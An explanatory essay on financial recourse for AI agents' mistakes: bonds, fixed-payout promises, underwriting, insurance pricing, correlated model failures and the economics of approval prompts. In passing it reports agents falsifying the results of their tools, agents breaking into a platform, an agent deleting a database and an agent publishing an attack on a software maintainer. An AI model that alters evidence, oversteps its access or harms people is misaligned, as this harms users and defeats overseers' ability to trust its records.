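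The provider registers a contract in advance for each kind of compensable action. In the main example, an agent may delete rows in one named part of a database. The contract identifies that part, the method for restoring a snapshot, the losses it covers, the acceptable evidence and the deadlines. It also has a formula that converts lost rows and downtime into a payout of up to $1,000, backed by a $10,000 bond. Recourse doesn't allow an action if its contract is too vague for software to check.

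Suppose the agent deletes 5,000 rows by mistake, and the contract pays $2 for each row that stays lost. The claim then proceeds as follows:

1. The software around the agent signs a receipt that records the database before and after the deletion.
2. The restore procedure runs and recovers 4,700 rows.
3. A second receipt records the recovery and the 300 missing rows.
4. The customer claims $600, the amount the formula gives.
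5. Anyone who thinks the claim is false has a limited time to challenge it. If nobody does, the bond pays.

Repairing the damage before paying compensation reduces the payout. It also shows how much loss remains, which someone would have to estimate if payment came first. If no valid recovery receipt arrives by the deadline, Recourse freezes the bond and either applies a default rule from the contract or sends the case to an arbitrator.

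The agent can keep working while claims are open, as long as the bond is large enough. Recourse requires *B* ≥ *E* + *P*, where *B* is the bond, *E* is the total that open claims might cost, and *P* is the largest payout for the next action. With a $10,000 bond and nine open claims of $1,000 each, the agent can take one more action whose payout is capped at $1,000. If a tenth $1,000 claim is open, the agent can't take that action unless the provider adds money or a claim closes.

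### When it pays to challenge a claim

Because Recourse pays unchallenged claims automatically, somebody has to check them. The claimant puts up a deposit, and so does anyone who disputes the claim. In Recourse's model, the winner takes the loser's deposit.

Let *b* be the claimant's deposit and *γ* the challenger's deposit as a fraction of *b*. Let *c* be the cost of inspecting the claim and *p* the probability that a challenge succeeds. A successful challenger gains *b*, and an unsuccessful one loses *γb*. Challenging therefore pays if

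*pb* − (1 − *p*)*γb* − *c* > 0.

Solving for *p* gives the break-even probability:

*p\** = (*γ* + *c/b*) / (1 + *γ*)

If both deposits are $1,000 and inspection costs $50, *p\** is 1.05/2, so a challenger needs to be at least 52.5% sure that the claim is false. Halving the challenger's deposit reduces *p\** to 36.7%, but also makes harassing honest claimants cheaper.

The formula overstates the challenger's reward under UMA, the system that Recourse uses. UMA is an oracle, a service that supplies smart contracts with facts from outside the blockchain. According to UMA's *Setting Custom Bond and Liveness Parameters*, a successful challenger receives only half of the loser's deposit, and UMA keeps the rest. If the challenger received all of it, someone caught making a false claim could rush to challenge it themselves and recover the whole deposit. With this rule, the break-even probability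 becomes (*γ* + *c/b*) / (½ + *γ*).

| Each side's deposit | Cost of inspection | Break-even if the winner takes the whole deposit | Break-even under UMA's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $50 | 52.5% | 70% |
| $250 | $50 | 60% | 80% |
| $100 | $50 | 75% | 100% |

With $100 deposits, a challenger who is certain to win receives $50, just enough to pay for the inspection. False claims backed by small deposits may therefore go unchallenged.

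These figures apply to a stranger who checks claims for profit. The provider has more reason to challenge, because a successful challenge also saves it the payout. For a false $800 claim with $1,000 deposits, its break-even probability under UMA's rule is about 46%. A provider that wasn't checking claims would still lose the payout. When Bindschaedler and colleagues simulated inflated claims with nobody to challenge them, losses were about five times as high as in the cooperative case.

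Challenges to UMA's answers are rare. Nechepurenko (2026), in *Resolution Is Not Settlement, Part I*, counted 1,604 disputes for 159,447 proposed answers, or about 1%, on Polymarket, a betting site that uses UMA to decide who has won. The rate could be low because the deposits deter false answers or because few people check, and the count can't show which.

### How much harm Recourse covered

Bindschaedler and colleagues tested Recourse in a simulation of faulty database changes. They measured harm in artificial units, counting one deleted row as one unit. The table shows results from one setting of the test.

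| Design | Harm done | Repaired | Paid for | Left uncompensated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 6,796 | 0 | 0 | 6,796 |
| Permission rules and local repair | 6,796 | 1,796 | 0 | 5,000 |
| Human approval | 3,967 | 0 | 0 | 3,967 |
| Central escrow | 5,464 | 1,796 | 1,198 | 2,470 |
| Recourse | 5,464 | 1,796 | 1,198 | 2,470 |

In ten repeats of the test, each with a different random starting point, Recourse cut uncompensated harm by 49.8% (margin of error ±12.6 percentage points) compared with permission rules and local repair.

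Payouts account for less than half of the improvement in the table. Uncompensated harm fell by 2,530 units, of which the bond paid for 1,198. The other 1,332 units of harm never occurred, because Recourse blocked some of the actions. The conditions for using the bond worked partly as a gate, and the harm figures don't count any useful work that the gate may have stopped.

The central escrow did exactly as well as Recourse. It holds both the provider's bond and the price, and it uses the same payout formula, but one company keeps the money and decides when to release it. Using a blockchain instead protects customers from a company that refuses to pay, blocks a dispute or loses the records. Customers who already trust a bank or marketplace to hold the deposit would gain little from the blockchain.

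### A fixed payment for a broken promise

In *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance*, Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues (2026) propose a different kind of bond. Each provider deposits its own money and forfeits a fixed amount whenever its agent breaks a specific promise. Although the title calls this insurance, the system has no premiums and doesn't pool risk among providers.

Suppose a provider promises that its email assistant will write only to addresses on an approved list. The provider registers the rule, the list and a payout of 0.1 ETH (ether, Ethereum's currency), and deposits a reserve. To change the rule or the list, it must register a new promise.

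As the assistant works, software logs each tool call, including the recipient of every email. After each entry, it sends the user a signed digital fingerprint of the log so far. It also records fingerprints on the blockchain from time to time. The log itself stays with the provider because it may contain private information.

A user who notices a stray email can file a challenge, with a small deposit to discourage baseless ones. The provider then has three days to send the log to an independent verifier, which compares it with the fingerprints and runs the registered rule. If the assistant broke the promise, the user receives 0.1 ETH and gets the deposit back. Otherwise, the provider keeps the deposit. The user also wins if the log is missing or doesn't match the fingerprints, so the provider can't avoid paying by withholding it.

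Recourse measures the loss, whereas this system pays an amount the provider set in advance. The user receives 0.1 ETH whether the stray email contained a lunch menu or a client list. This avoids arguments about damages, but the payment may bear no relation to the harm.

Hua and colleagues tested how often the rules would confirm a real violation. They ran agents on three standard sets of tasks and checked the logs. They then changed the software for two of the sets so it recorded more, including the user's explicit approval of particular actions.

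| Test | Runs with violations | Detected with original records | Detected with fuller records |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo (attacks through planted instructions) | 427 | 93.4% | Not retested |
| τ³-bench (airline and retail customer service) | 274 | 17.9% | 59.9% |
| ClawsBench (office work) | 8 | 37.5% | 37.5% |
| All | 709 | 63.6% | 79.8% |

The overall rate of 63.6% averages very different results across the tests. The system was good at spotting money or messages sent to a forbidden destination, but it missed four in five violations in customer service, where the rules often depend on what the customer has agreed to. Detection more than tripled once agents had to record that agreement explicitly. An approval gate can therefore make a bond more useful by creating evidence for a later claim.

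The detection rates also depend on the accuracy of the labels. Three AI models decided by majority vote which customer-service and office runs contained violations. They agreed with a human check on 27 of 30 customer-service runs and 24 of 30 office runs, but in the office sample they caught only one of the five violations that people found.

The system wrongly flagged 6.7% of the runs without violations when it used the original records, and 7.4% when it used the fuller ones. In one case, a user asked the agent to email hotel details to their wife and gave her address. The address wasn't on the approved list, so the system would have made the provider pay for an email the user wanted. A dishonest user could exploit errors like this, or could trick the agent into a real violation. Hua and colleagues accept the second risk because they think agents should follow their policies even when users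 try to manipulate them.

Users would be compensated less often than the detection rates suggest, because they have to notice the violation first. They generally have 30 days after a session ends to file a challenge.

The system costs very little to run. On Base, a low-cost network built on Ethereum, filing a challenge cost about half a cent and the verdict about a fifth of a cent. Bindschaedler and colleagues estimated $278 to settle a Recourse claim on the same network, but they assumed much higher fees. Blockchain fees are therefore probably not a serious obstacle to either system.

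### The eleventh claimant

The number of claims a reserve can pay is the reserve divided by the payout, rounded down. A reserve of 1 ETH covers ten payouts of 0.1 ETH. All of the provider's users share that reserve, and the system sets aside money for claims in the order they arrive.

The eleventh claimant can still file, but joins a queue. If the verifier upholds the claim, the claimant gets the deposit back at once but must wait for the 0.1 ETH until one of the first ten claims fails or somebody adds to the reserve. If neither happens, the claimant never receives the 0.1 ETH.

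Hua and colleagues let the provider choose the size of the reserve and don't tie it to the number of users. If a faulty update made the assistant break its promise to 1,000 users, their claims would total 100 ETH, and the reserve could pay only ten of those claims. Recourse would stop admitting actions before such a shortfall, because its bond must always cover the next payout.

A provider can also empty the reserve deliberately. If it finds a reliable way to make its agent break a promise, it can trigger the violation in its own sessions, file ten claims and recover its money before real users file theirs. Users can check the reserve before starting work, but it may be empty by the time they need it. Hua and colleagues point out that the empty reserve would be public, which would damage the provider's reputation. That would do little to deter a provider that is about to close.

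### Adding an underwriter

A third proposal, *Quantifying Trust* (Hua, Peng and colleagues, 2026), combines escrow and a bond with an outside guarantor. It distinguishes the fee a user pays for an agent's work from the money the agent handles. Escrow is enough for the fee, because the user can inspect the work before the provider gets paid. It can't protect money that the agent must spend or invest before anyone can judge the result.

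In their example, Andy wants an agent to exchange $10 for Canadian dollars. The $2 fee goes into escrow. An underwriter, a company that takes on a risk in return for payment, offers to cover the $10 for a premium of 20 cents, provided the agent's provider deposits $1 as collateral. After Andy pays the premium and the provider deposits the dollar, the agent receives the $10. If the exchange fails in a way the policy covers, the provider can forfeit its collateral, and the underwriter reimburses Andy up to the agreed limit.

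If Andy declines to pay the premium or the provider refuses to deposit collateral, the job goes ahead only if Andy expressly accepts the risk. If Andy is covered, the underwriter can approve releasing the money in his place. Under this scheme, a promise of compensation partly replaces consent to the individual transaction.

The premium depends on how much the collateral leaves uncovered. If *M* is the amount at risk, *D* the collateral, *q* the estimated probability of a covered failure and *λ* the underwriter's markup, then

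premium = *q*(*M* − *D*)(1 + *λ*).

For a $100 job with $40 of collateral and a 10% chance of failure, the premium is $6 without a markup and $9.60 with a 60% markup. More collateral lowers the premium but ties up more of the provider's money.

The researchers simulated 5,000 jobs with an average failure rate of 15%. At first they assumed the underwriter knew the true risk of each job.

| Markup | Users who chose cover | Reduction in users' losses | Underwriter's final balance |
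|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.6% | 61% | −1,412 |
| 100% | 12.6% | 24% | Positive |

Without a markup, the underwriter had no margin for unusually large losses and became insolvent. A markup of 10% was enough to keep it solvent, and its balance was highest at 60%. Higher prices drove users away, and those without cover bore their own losses. The collateral requirement also prevented some risky jobs, which reduced failures by 12% to 23%.

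The loss figures make the scheme look better than it is because they leave out the premiums users paid, and because the simulation pays every covered claim even if the underwriter has run out of money. The distortion is greatest when the underwriter misses every risky job. Premiums then look cheap, 82% of users buy cover, and the underwriter finishes 67,483 in debt. The loss figures would suggest that users were very well protected, even though the underwriter couldn't pay their claims.

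All these results come from invented failure rates and simple rules for how users and providers behave. They show how price, cover and solvency affect one another, but not what real cover would cost. *Quantifying Trust* describes estimating risk as the main obstacle, ahead of the mechanics of payment.

### Judgement and evidence

Automatic payment works only if software can confirm a breach, which it can't do for a request like "something nice". Recourse sends subjective claims to arbitrators, which brings back some of the cost and delay that a bond was supposed to avoid. Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues exclude such claims.

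They also considered how their system would have handled nine reported incidents, including the Replit deletion. It would not have helped in one, where an agent published an article attacking a software maintainer who had rejected its code. The log could have shown the article but not whether it was defamatory. In other cases, the outcome depends on the tool the agent used. A dedicated email tool would leave a record of each deleted message, whereas a shell command could delete thousands and leave only its own text in the log. With the shell command, the verifier could check whether the user had approved the command but not what the command did.

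Judges can get even factual questions wrong. UMA settles disputed answers by a vote of people who have deposited its tokens. *The Oracle Is Not Enough* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a Polymarket question about whether Ukraine would agree to an American mineral deal before April 2025. People had traded about $7 million on it. Public evidence showed no qualifying agreement yet, but the process settled on "yes".

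Liu and colleagues argue that the judges need to post a bond too. In their design, controlling a vote requires a stake at least as large as the profit from a false result, and a second, more trusted reviewer can take that stake from judges who vote wrongly. If someone could gain $50,000 from a false verdict on an agent's bond, swinging the vote should require at least $50,000 in deposits that can be forfeited.

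The evidence itself may be false. Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues cite an investigation of OpenAI agents that broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, in which the evaluation group METR found that agents had altered the results their tools returned in about 7% of the transcripts reviewed. To test their own safeguards, Hua and colleagues had a provider delete the record of a forbidden action before committing the log to the blockchain. The verifier found no violation unless the user had kept a signed fingerprint, in which case it detected the mismatch and the user won. Protection against a dishonest provider therefore depends on the user's software storing the fingerprints.

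Fingerprints can reveal later changes to an entry but can't prove that the original was true. Hua and colleagues assume that the provider has installed the recording software correctly and hasn't modified it. To address this, Recourse allows automatic payment only if an independent party, such as the database's host, has signed the receipt or anyone can check it against public data. Its prototype doesn't yet meet that standard. In trials with real database and coding software, the provider's own software signed every receipt, so Recourse's rules would have sent all of those claims to arbitration.

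### Losses above the deposit, and money that sits idle

A bond guarantees only its stated payout. If a deleted database costs a firm $50,000 and the Recourse contract has a $1,000 cap, the firm still loses $49,000. But $1,000 is more than a $20-a-month subscriber could claim under OpenAI's 2025 terms, and it is set aside before the agent acts.

Raising the cap means locking up more money. In Bindschaedler and colleagues' tests, a bond of half the maximum payout did not fully cover some valid claims. Raising the bond above the maximum payout didn't reduce losses from independent failures, and the share of the money in use fell from 67% to 3%. A larger bond helped only when many failures came at once. A bond of ten times the maximum payout fully covered bursts of eight failures but not bursts of sixteen.

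Locking up money in bonds could cost a provider more than it charges for the service. A provider that deposits a separate $10,000 bond for each of 500 customers has to lock up $5 million. If that money could earn 5% a year elsewhere, the bonds cost $250,000 a year, or $500 per customer. That is more than twice the $240 a year a customer would pay for a $20 monthly subscription.

The provider could use one deposit to back several promises, which is called restaking in cryptocurrency. Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues suggest this to use reserves more efficiently. But *Collateral Architecture and Correlated Slashing in Liquid Restaking* (2026) concludes that reusing collateral increases exposure much as borrowing does, and that spreading deposits more widely can't remove the risk of failures with a common cause. This risk is especially serious for agents, because all of a provider's customers may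 depend on the same model. An insurer covering many providers could hold less money against each, but it would face the same risk if those providers had built their agents on one model.

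## Insurance for agents' mistakes

A bond can pay for a provider's ordinary failures, but few providers can set aside enough for a rare, very large one. Insurance pools that risk. Many providers each pay a premium, and the insurer uses the money to cover the losses that a few of them cause.

Suppose 1,000 providers each have a 1% chance a year of causing a $500,000 loss, and their failures are independent. The insurer charges each the expected loss, $5,000, plus a loading, the markup that covers running costs, profit and bad years. With a 40% loading, each provider pays $7,000 and the insurer collects $7 million. It expects ten losses, costing $5 million, and could pay for fourteen if it spent all the premiums on claims. About one year in twelve would have more than fourteen losses, so the insurer also needs capital of its own. With another $3 million it could pay for twenty losses and would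 run short in fewer than one year in 500. If the same providers posted full bonds instead, they would tie up $500 million.

The insurer also has to estimate the chance of a loss accurately. If the true chance is 2%, the same insurer runs short of money in more than two years out of five. Insurers normally estimate this from past claims, but they have few claims involving agents, according to Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026).

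### Providers that can't pay

The providers that most need insurance may be the least willing to buy it. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) analyses parties that can't fully pay for the harm they might cause. Someone with $30,000 treats a $100,000 liability the same as a $30,000 one, because $30,000 is all they can lose.

Suppose a small provider has $30,000, and its coding agent has a 5% chance each year of destroying customer data worth $100,000. A safeguard costing $2,000 a year would cut the chance to 1%, preventing $4,000 of expected harm, so it is worth buying. But the provider can't lose more than its $30,000, so the safeguard would save it only 4% of that, or $1,200, and it doesn't buy it. In Shavell's notation, the best level of care *x* minimizes *x* + *p*(*x*)*ℓ*, where *p*(*x*) is the chance of an accident and *ℓ* is the loss. A risk-neutral provider with assets *y*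 smaller than *ℓ* minimizes *x* + *p*(*x*)*y* instead.

Under strict liability, where a provider owes damages however careful it was, this provider would need at least $50,000 at stake before the safeguard paid for itself. Under a negligence rule, $40,000 would be enough, because a provider that takes proper care owes nothing, so the safeguard would remove its whole expected liability. Shavell finds that, in general, a negligence rule reduces the problem without removing it.

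Insurance looks like poor value to such a provider. Without a loading, full cover would cost $5,000 a year, of which $3,500 would go towards harm the provider could never have paid for itself. Shavell shows that a party with too few assets may reasonably decline cover even if it dislikes risk. Such parties also take on too many risky activities because they don't pay for all the harm they cause.

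The problem is worse for an agent that holds its own funds, for example in a cryptocurrency wallet. If the wallet contains $200 and the agent causes a $10,000 loss, the victim can recover at most $200. The people who build and run the agent determine how careful it is, and they have little financial reason to improve it if their liability is limited to what the wallet holds. They could also divide their money among many small wallets to limit what any victim could recover. One of Shavell's remedies is to extend liability to someone with more assets and some control, as the law does when it makes employers pay for their employees' mistakes. For an agent, that would usually be the provider.

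A contractual cap can weaken a rich provider's incentive to prevent mistakes in the same way. If OpenAI owes a subscriber at most $240, preventing a $3,000 mistake saves it no more in damages than preventing a $240 one. OpenAI may still lose customers, so the comparison isn't exact.

Lawmakers could require providers to hold a minimum amount of money, but Shavell points out that this would exclude firms that could afford the expected harm but not the worst case. The small provider can pay $5,000 for a premium but not $100,000 for a bond. Compulsory insurance would let it operate while making it bear the average cost of its agent's mistakes. Whether the provider would also take more care depends on what the insurer can observe.

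### Moral hazard

Moral hazard is the tendency of insured people to take less care because someone else will pay. The table shows what the small provider would save in a year by buying the $2,000 safeguard, assuming premiums without a loading.

| Arrangement | Saving | Does the safeguard pay? |
|---|---|---|
| No insurance, and enough money to pay the full $100,000 | $4,000 | Yes |
| No insurance, and only $30,000 | $1,200 | No |
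| Full insurance at a fixed premium | $0 | No |
| Full insurance, with a premium that falls from $5,000 to $1,000 if the safeguard is in place | $4,000 | Yes |
| Insurance at a fixed premium, with the provider paying the first $30,000 of a loss | $1,200 | No |

The last row describes a deductible, the part of each loss that the insured party pays itself. Deductibles are a standard remedy for moral hazard, but they work badly for providers with little money. The provider in this example would need a $50,000 deductible to make the safeguard worthwhile, which is more than it has.

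The insurer therefore has to check for the safeguard and adjust the premium for it. Shavell (2005) concludes in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* that compulsory insurance tends to improve care if insurers can observe it and to reduce care if they can't. For agents, an audit can confirm that backups exist or that software enforces the approval gate, but it is harder to verify that staff read what they approve.

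Insurers can also exclude losses caused by particular kinds of carelessness, such as running an agent with its permission checks off. That gives the provider a reason to keep the checks on. But if the provider switches them off anyway and can't pay, the customer bears the loss.

### Pricing from the agent's own records

An agent's execution record, or trace, could show insurers much of what an audit misses. In *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*, Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026) propose trace-economic underwriting, which sets prices from these records. They argue that an insurer can't set a price based on the model alone, because the same command may be harmless in a test system and ruinous in a bank. Their unit of insurance is one customer's task together with the trace of what the agent did.

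Fixed rules sort each action in the trace into a class, such as reading, writing or deleting. The rules then score it on five properties, including how far damage could spread and whether anyone can reverse it. Irreversibility multiplies the rest of the score, so an action that only reads data adds no risk. Finally, the method combines the trace's score with the customer's circumstances and the contract to estimate the expected claim:

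*L* = *p* × *v* × (1 − *r*) × E[min(max(*S* − *D*, 0), *C*)]

Here *p* is the chance of a claim, *v* is a discount for uncertainty about whether the agent caused the loss, and *r* is the share the customer pays. *S* is the size of the loss, *D* the deductible and *C* the limit, and E is the average over possible losses. Suppose an agent is about to change a live database. The chance of a claim is 2%, the loss would be $30,000, and the agent would clearly be responsible, so no discount applies. If the policy has a $5,000 deductible and a $50,000 limit, and the customer's share is 20%, the expected claim is 2% × 80% × $25,000, or $400.

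The same estimate of the expected claim determines when the agent should ask a person to review an action. If a review costs $50 and would halve an expected claim of $400, it saves $200 and is worth doing. If the possible loss were only $6,000, the expected claim would be $16. A review would then save only $8, so the agent should proceed without asking.

Xu and colleagues tested the pricing on 25,000 simulated tasks. Charging everyone the same price produced an average error of $17,700 per task, and using the traces reduced it to $569. Under the single price, low-risk customers overpaid by $17,000 to $20,000 per task, while some financial firms underpaid by up to $55,000. Low-risk customers would then leave and the price would rise for those who remained, a process called adverse selection. The improvement is less impressive because similar rules generated both the prices and the losses used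 to test them.

They also applied the method to 1,000 real traces from coding agents, with estimated losses attached. Better pricing alone did not reduce the worst losses, since a premium only moves a loss to the insurer. Intervening when the expected saving justified it cut the average loss in the worst 5% of cases by 72%, to $3,100. A panel of AI reviewers gave about the same protection but required review of 51.3% of the tasks, compared with 18.8% under the intervention approach.

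These results depend on how much loss a review prevents, which Xu and colleagues assumed rather than measured. In the experiments on approval, people caught between 14% and 76% of harmful actions, depending largely on how common those actions were and what the prompt showed. The risk score is also a weak predictor. In a test on 5,000 coding traces, it identified the riskier of two runs about 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Experts who reviewed 300 of the method's labels accepted 295 unchanged, but Xu and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't validate the dollar amounts, which come from public incidents rather than insurers' claims.

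The method requires the agent to have a defined role with limited permissions, such as bookkeeping or code review, so that the insurer can compare one trace with others. Xu and colleagues consider a general-purpose agent uninsurable on these terms. A personal assistant that buys shoes one day and rewrites a contract the next would not qualify unless the insurer covered each role separately.

### Policies on sale

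Insurers already sell cover for agents, mostly to businesses. In January, Armilla AI (2026) raised the limit on its liability policy to $25 million per organization, with enhanced cover for autonomous agents. Prime One, a cyber policy from the American insurer Cowbell, expressly includes AI incidents. It offers up to $10 million of cover to firms with annual revenues between $250 million and $1 billion.

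Cowbell will begin selling a standalone AI liability policy to smaller American businesses on 1 January 2027. According to Insurance Journal's *Cowbell to Offer Standalone AI Liability Insurance for US SMEs* (2026), the policy applies if an AI tool exceeds its authorized scope or "acts without required approval". It can cover losses from unapproved actions, usage charges run up by an agent stuck in a loop, and claims by other people. The policy therefore combines the two designs, because the insurer would pay when an approval gate fails.

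Bacudo (2026), in *Cowbell launches AI liability cover for small firms*, describes one of Cowbell's example claims. An agent misreads approval statuses and pays some suppliers twice without anyone signing off. The firm asks for the money back, but one supplier has gone into liquidation. The policy covers the money the firm can't recover. To limit moral hazard, Cowbell considers how well a business monitors its agents, how much authority they have and what controls govern them.

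Cowbell sells this policy on a "non-admitted" basis, meaning through an insurer that the state has not licensed in the ordinary way. In most states, no guarantee fund would pay the claims if that insurer failed. Insurers advertise their coverage limits but seldom publish prices for agent cover, and Cowbell's launch announcement for the new policy gave neither a limit nor a price, so it is hard to tell whether a small firm could afford to insure its agent.

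### AIUC-1

A startup called the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) connects insurance to safety testing. Fortune (2025) reported that it launched in July 2025 with $15 million from investors and a plan to provide standards, audits and insurance for agents. Its standard, AIUC-1, requires an audit of a company's policies and technical safeguards. According to LRQA, a firm that offers these audits, certified companies also put their agents through thousands of simulated attacks every quarter.

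ElevenLabs, which makes AI voice agents, was the first company to obtain insurance based on AIUC-1 certification. The policy covers what the company's agents do when customers deploy them, according to InsurTech Insights' *ElevenLabs Secures AI Agent Insurance with AIUC-1 Certification*. In June the Cloud Security Alliance (2026), an industry body, began letting certified companies display the AIUC-1 mark in its public registry.

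Regular testing is a sensible response to moral hazard, particularly since a provider can change its model after buying a policy. But AIUC writes the standard, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance. The security specialist Zeltser compares this with credit rating before 2008, when companies paid the agencies that rated them and ratings became inflated. AIUC's founders reply that their business would lose money if certified agents caused claims. That incentive would be weaker if other insurers bore most of the losses while AIUC earned fees from certification.

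### What general insurers exclude

Ordinary policies may no longer help firms that don't buy special cover. The Insurance Services Office, a unit of the data company Verisk, writes standard policy wording that many insurers use. In January 2026 it introduced three optional exclusions for commercial general liability insurance, which mainly covers injuries, property damage, and harms such as defamation. Big "I"'s *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* explains that the broadest exclusion removes cover for all of these if they arise from generative AI. Of the other two, one applies only to defamation and similar harms, and the other only to injury and damage under product liability cover.

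The definition in the Insurance Services Office's *Exclusion* (2025) includes any machine-learning system that is trained on data and can create content or responses, such as text or code. The models behind today's agents fit this definition. The insurer Berkley goes further by excluding any use of AI "by any person or entity".

The standard exclusion alone makes little difference to someone whose agent buys the wrong shoes or deletes a database, because general liability policies don't usually cover purely financial losses or lost data anyway. It matters more to people who have no contract with the firm behind the agent, such as the software maintainer an agent attacked in an article. If that firm has no other cover and little money, someone who wins a defamation claim against it could collect almost nothing.

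It is unclear how many insurers have adopted the wording. A co-founder of Testudo predicted that 95% would do so immediately, but Testudo sells cover to fill the gap and so benefits if they do. The broker Gallagher's *What construction companies should know* says only that the broadest exclusion is beginning to appear on policies.

Claims Journal found that cyber insurers have mostly clarified their wording instead of adding exclusions. They generally still pay if an agent causes a conventional incident such as a data breach. The difficult cases are those in which an agent uses access its owner gave it to make an expensive decision, such as paying a supplier twice. Some insurers may not count that as a cyber loss.

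### Thousands of claims in a day

Pooling works because most providers don't fail in the same year. This is less true for agents, since many providers build on the same few models. Suppose a shopping agent's provider releases an update that confuses men's and women's sizes, and 4,000 users receive $94 shoes in the wrong size before anyone notices. The claims total $376,000, which an insurer can pay. Correlated losses are manageable if each one is small and the number of users is limited.

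Losses that happen together are much harder to insure if each one is large. Suppose the 1,000 providers' agents all use one model, and the 1% annual chance of a $500,000 loss is the chance of a faulty update that makes every agent fail. The expected loss per provider is still $5,000. But instead of about ten claims a year, the insurer would expect none in 99 years out of 100 and 1,000 in the other year. Those 1,000 claims would total $500 million, and the insurer's $10 million would cover only 2% of that.

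Adding more providers doesn't help. Xu and colleagues show that as their number grows, the variance of the average claim approaches

*q*(1 − *q*)(*E*<sub>common</sub> − *E*<sub>normal</sub>)²

and never falls to zero. Here *q* is the chance of the common failure, *E*<sub>common</sub> is the average claim when it happens, and *E*<sub>normal</sub> is the average claim when it doesn't. In the example, the average claim per provider has a standard deviation of about $50,000, however many providers join. If the 1,000 failures were independent, it would be about $1,600.

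Even without that kind of shared failure, rare large claims can ruin an insurer. In Xu and colleagues' simulations, premiums based mainly on expected losses covered a year's claims and costs in fewer than 5% of cases, despite the more accurate pricing. Adding a heavy charge for the worst outcomes raised that share to 79.8%, but fewer customers then bought insurance. The simulated insurer had no outside capital, so a real one would fail less often.

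For a failure that affects many organizations at once, Xu and colleagues recommend limits, exclusions, reinsurance (insurance for insurers) or government support. These measures mostly shift the loss rather than reduce it. If the insurer capped its payments at $10 million per event, it would survive, but each of the 1,000 claimants would get $10,000 towards a $500,000 loss. According to Claims Journal, some insurance executives say that parts of the industry are discussing exclusions for losses that one model causes at many organizations. A policy with such an exclusion would cover isolated mistakes but not the widespread failures that providers are least able to pay for themselves.

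Insurers could reduce the loss itself by requiring staged updates. If only 2% of the providers installed each update at first, and they discovered the fault before the others followed, 20 would fail instead of 1,000, and the insurer's $10 million would just cover their losses. Staging works for an agent that deletes a database on its first day, but less well for one of Cowbell's other examples, a bookkeeping agent that files tax returns using outdated rates. Clients might discover that mistake only when the penalties arrived, long after every provider had installed the update.

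## When asking is worth its cost

A provider with backups, a refund policy and insurance still has to decide when its agent should stop and ask. Asking always takes the user's time, but it helps only if the proposed action is wrong and the user notices. The provider can compare the time lost with the expected benefit using a few estimates and some arithmetic.

### The comparison

Suppose an agent could take an action alone or ask a reviewer first. Let

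- *q* be the chance that the action is wrong,
- *L* the loss if it is,
- *u* the share of that loss that someone can undo,
- *a* the cost of putting it right,
- *d* the catch rate,
- *c* the cost of asking,
- *f* the chance that the reviewer refuses a good action, and
- *b* the benefit of a good action.

A wrong action that goes ahead causes total harm of (1 − *u*)*L* + *a*, which is the part nobody can undo plus the cost of undoing the rest. The action is wrong with probability *q*, and the reviewer stops a share *d* of wrong actions, so asking prevents harm of *q·d·*[(1 − *u*)*L* + *a*] on average.

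The user pays *c* every time the agent asks. With probability 1 − *q* the action was good, and the reviewer then refuses it with probability *f*, which wastes its benefit. Asking is better when

*q·d·*[(1 − *u*)*L* + *a*] > *c* + (1 − *q*)·*f·b*.

The table applies this to a $200 loss with *q* = 2%, *c* = $1 and *f* = 0. These values are illustrative, but the habitual reviewer's catch rate is the one Anthropic measured in its testers.

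| What someone can undo | Reviewer | Harm prevented, on average | After the $1 cost of asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Attentive (*d* = 90%) | $3.60 | $2.60 gain |
| Nothing | Habitual (*d* = 13.6%) | $0.54 | $0.46 loss |
| 90%, at a cost of $5 | Attentive | $0.45 | $0.55 loss |
| 90%, at a cost of $5 | Habitual | $0.07 | $0.93 loss |

A good undo feature can make asking wasteful even if the reviewer is careful. If nobody can undo the action, asking a careful reviewer is worthwhile once the possible loss exceeds $56, but asking one who approves out of habit is worthwhile only when it exceeds $368.

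The undo feature helps only if someone notices the mistake in time. If the user notices only half the mistakes, the average share undone falls from 90% to 45% and the average cost of undoing falls to $2.50. An attentive reviewer then prevents $2.03 of harm, so asking is again worth its $1 cost.

Wrongly refusing actions can cost more than the time spent reading prompts. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, the prompt arranged around consequences led people to refuse 75.8% of harmful requests but also 14.2% of legitimate ones. Suppose a good action is worth $10 and a minute of the user's time $1. For the $200 loss that nobody can undo, that prompt prevents $3.03 of harm, takes $0.55 of reading time and loses $1.39 to wrong refusals. Its net gain is $1.09, compared with $0.71 for the short description. Both gains are probably too high, because harmful requests were unusually common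 in that experiment.

### Why compensation is not in the formula

Compensation moves a loss from one party to another without reducing it, so it doesn't affect whether asking was worthwhile. Handling a claim does take work, however, which should be counted in *a*.

The provider usually decides when the agent asks, and the compensation it would owe affects whether it has reason to count the loss. Suppose an agent has a 2% chance of booking a $3,000 holiday on the wrong dates, and nobody can undo the booking. An attentive reviewer who catches 90% of such errors would prevent $54 of harm on average. If the provider's contract caps its liability at $240, asking saves the provider an average of only $4.32 in damages.

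Full liability can lead to the opposite mistake, asking too often. In the case where asking prevents $0.45 of harm, a fully liable provider would ask to save itself $0.45, even though this takes a dollar's worth of the user's time. It has even more reason to ask if approval would shift the blame to the user. A fully compensated user who controls the settings has little reason to put up with prompts, which is why insurers might adjust premiums for how a firm supervises its agents. The decision is most likely to be right if the party making it bears both the loss and the cost of asking, or faces prices that reflect both.

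### Acting, asking or doing nothing

An agent can also do nothing, rather than act or ask. Horvitz explained this choice in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999) using LookOut, a Microsoft prototype that read a user's email and helped to schedule meetings. LookOut used the wording of a message to estimate the probability *p* that the user wanted to see the calendar or make an appointment. It could then open the calendar and fill in the details, ask the user, or do nothing.

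The value of each option depends on whether the user wants the help. Suppose the values are as follows, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Option | If the user wants help | If the user doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Act | 1.0 | 0 |
| Ask | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Do nothing | 0.4 | 0.8 |

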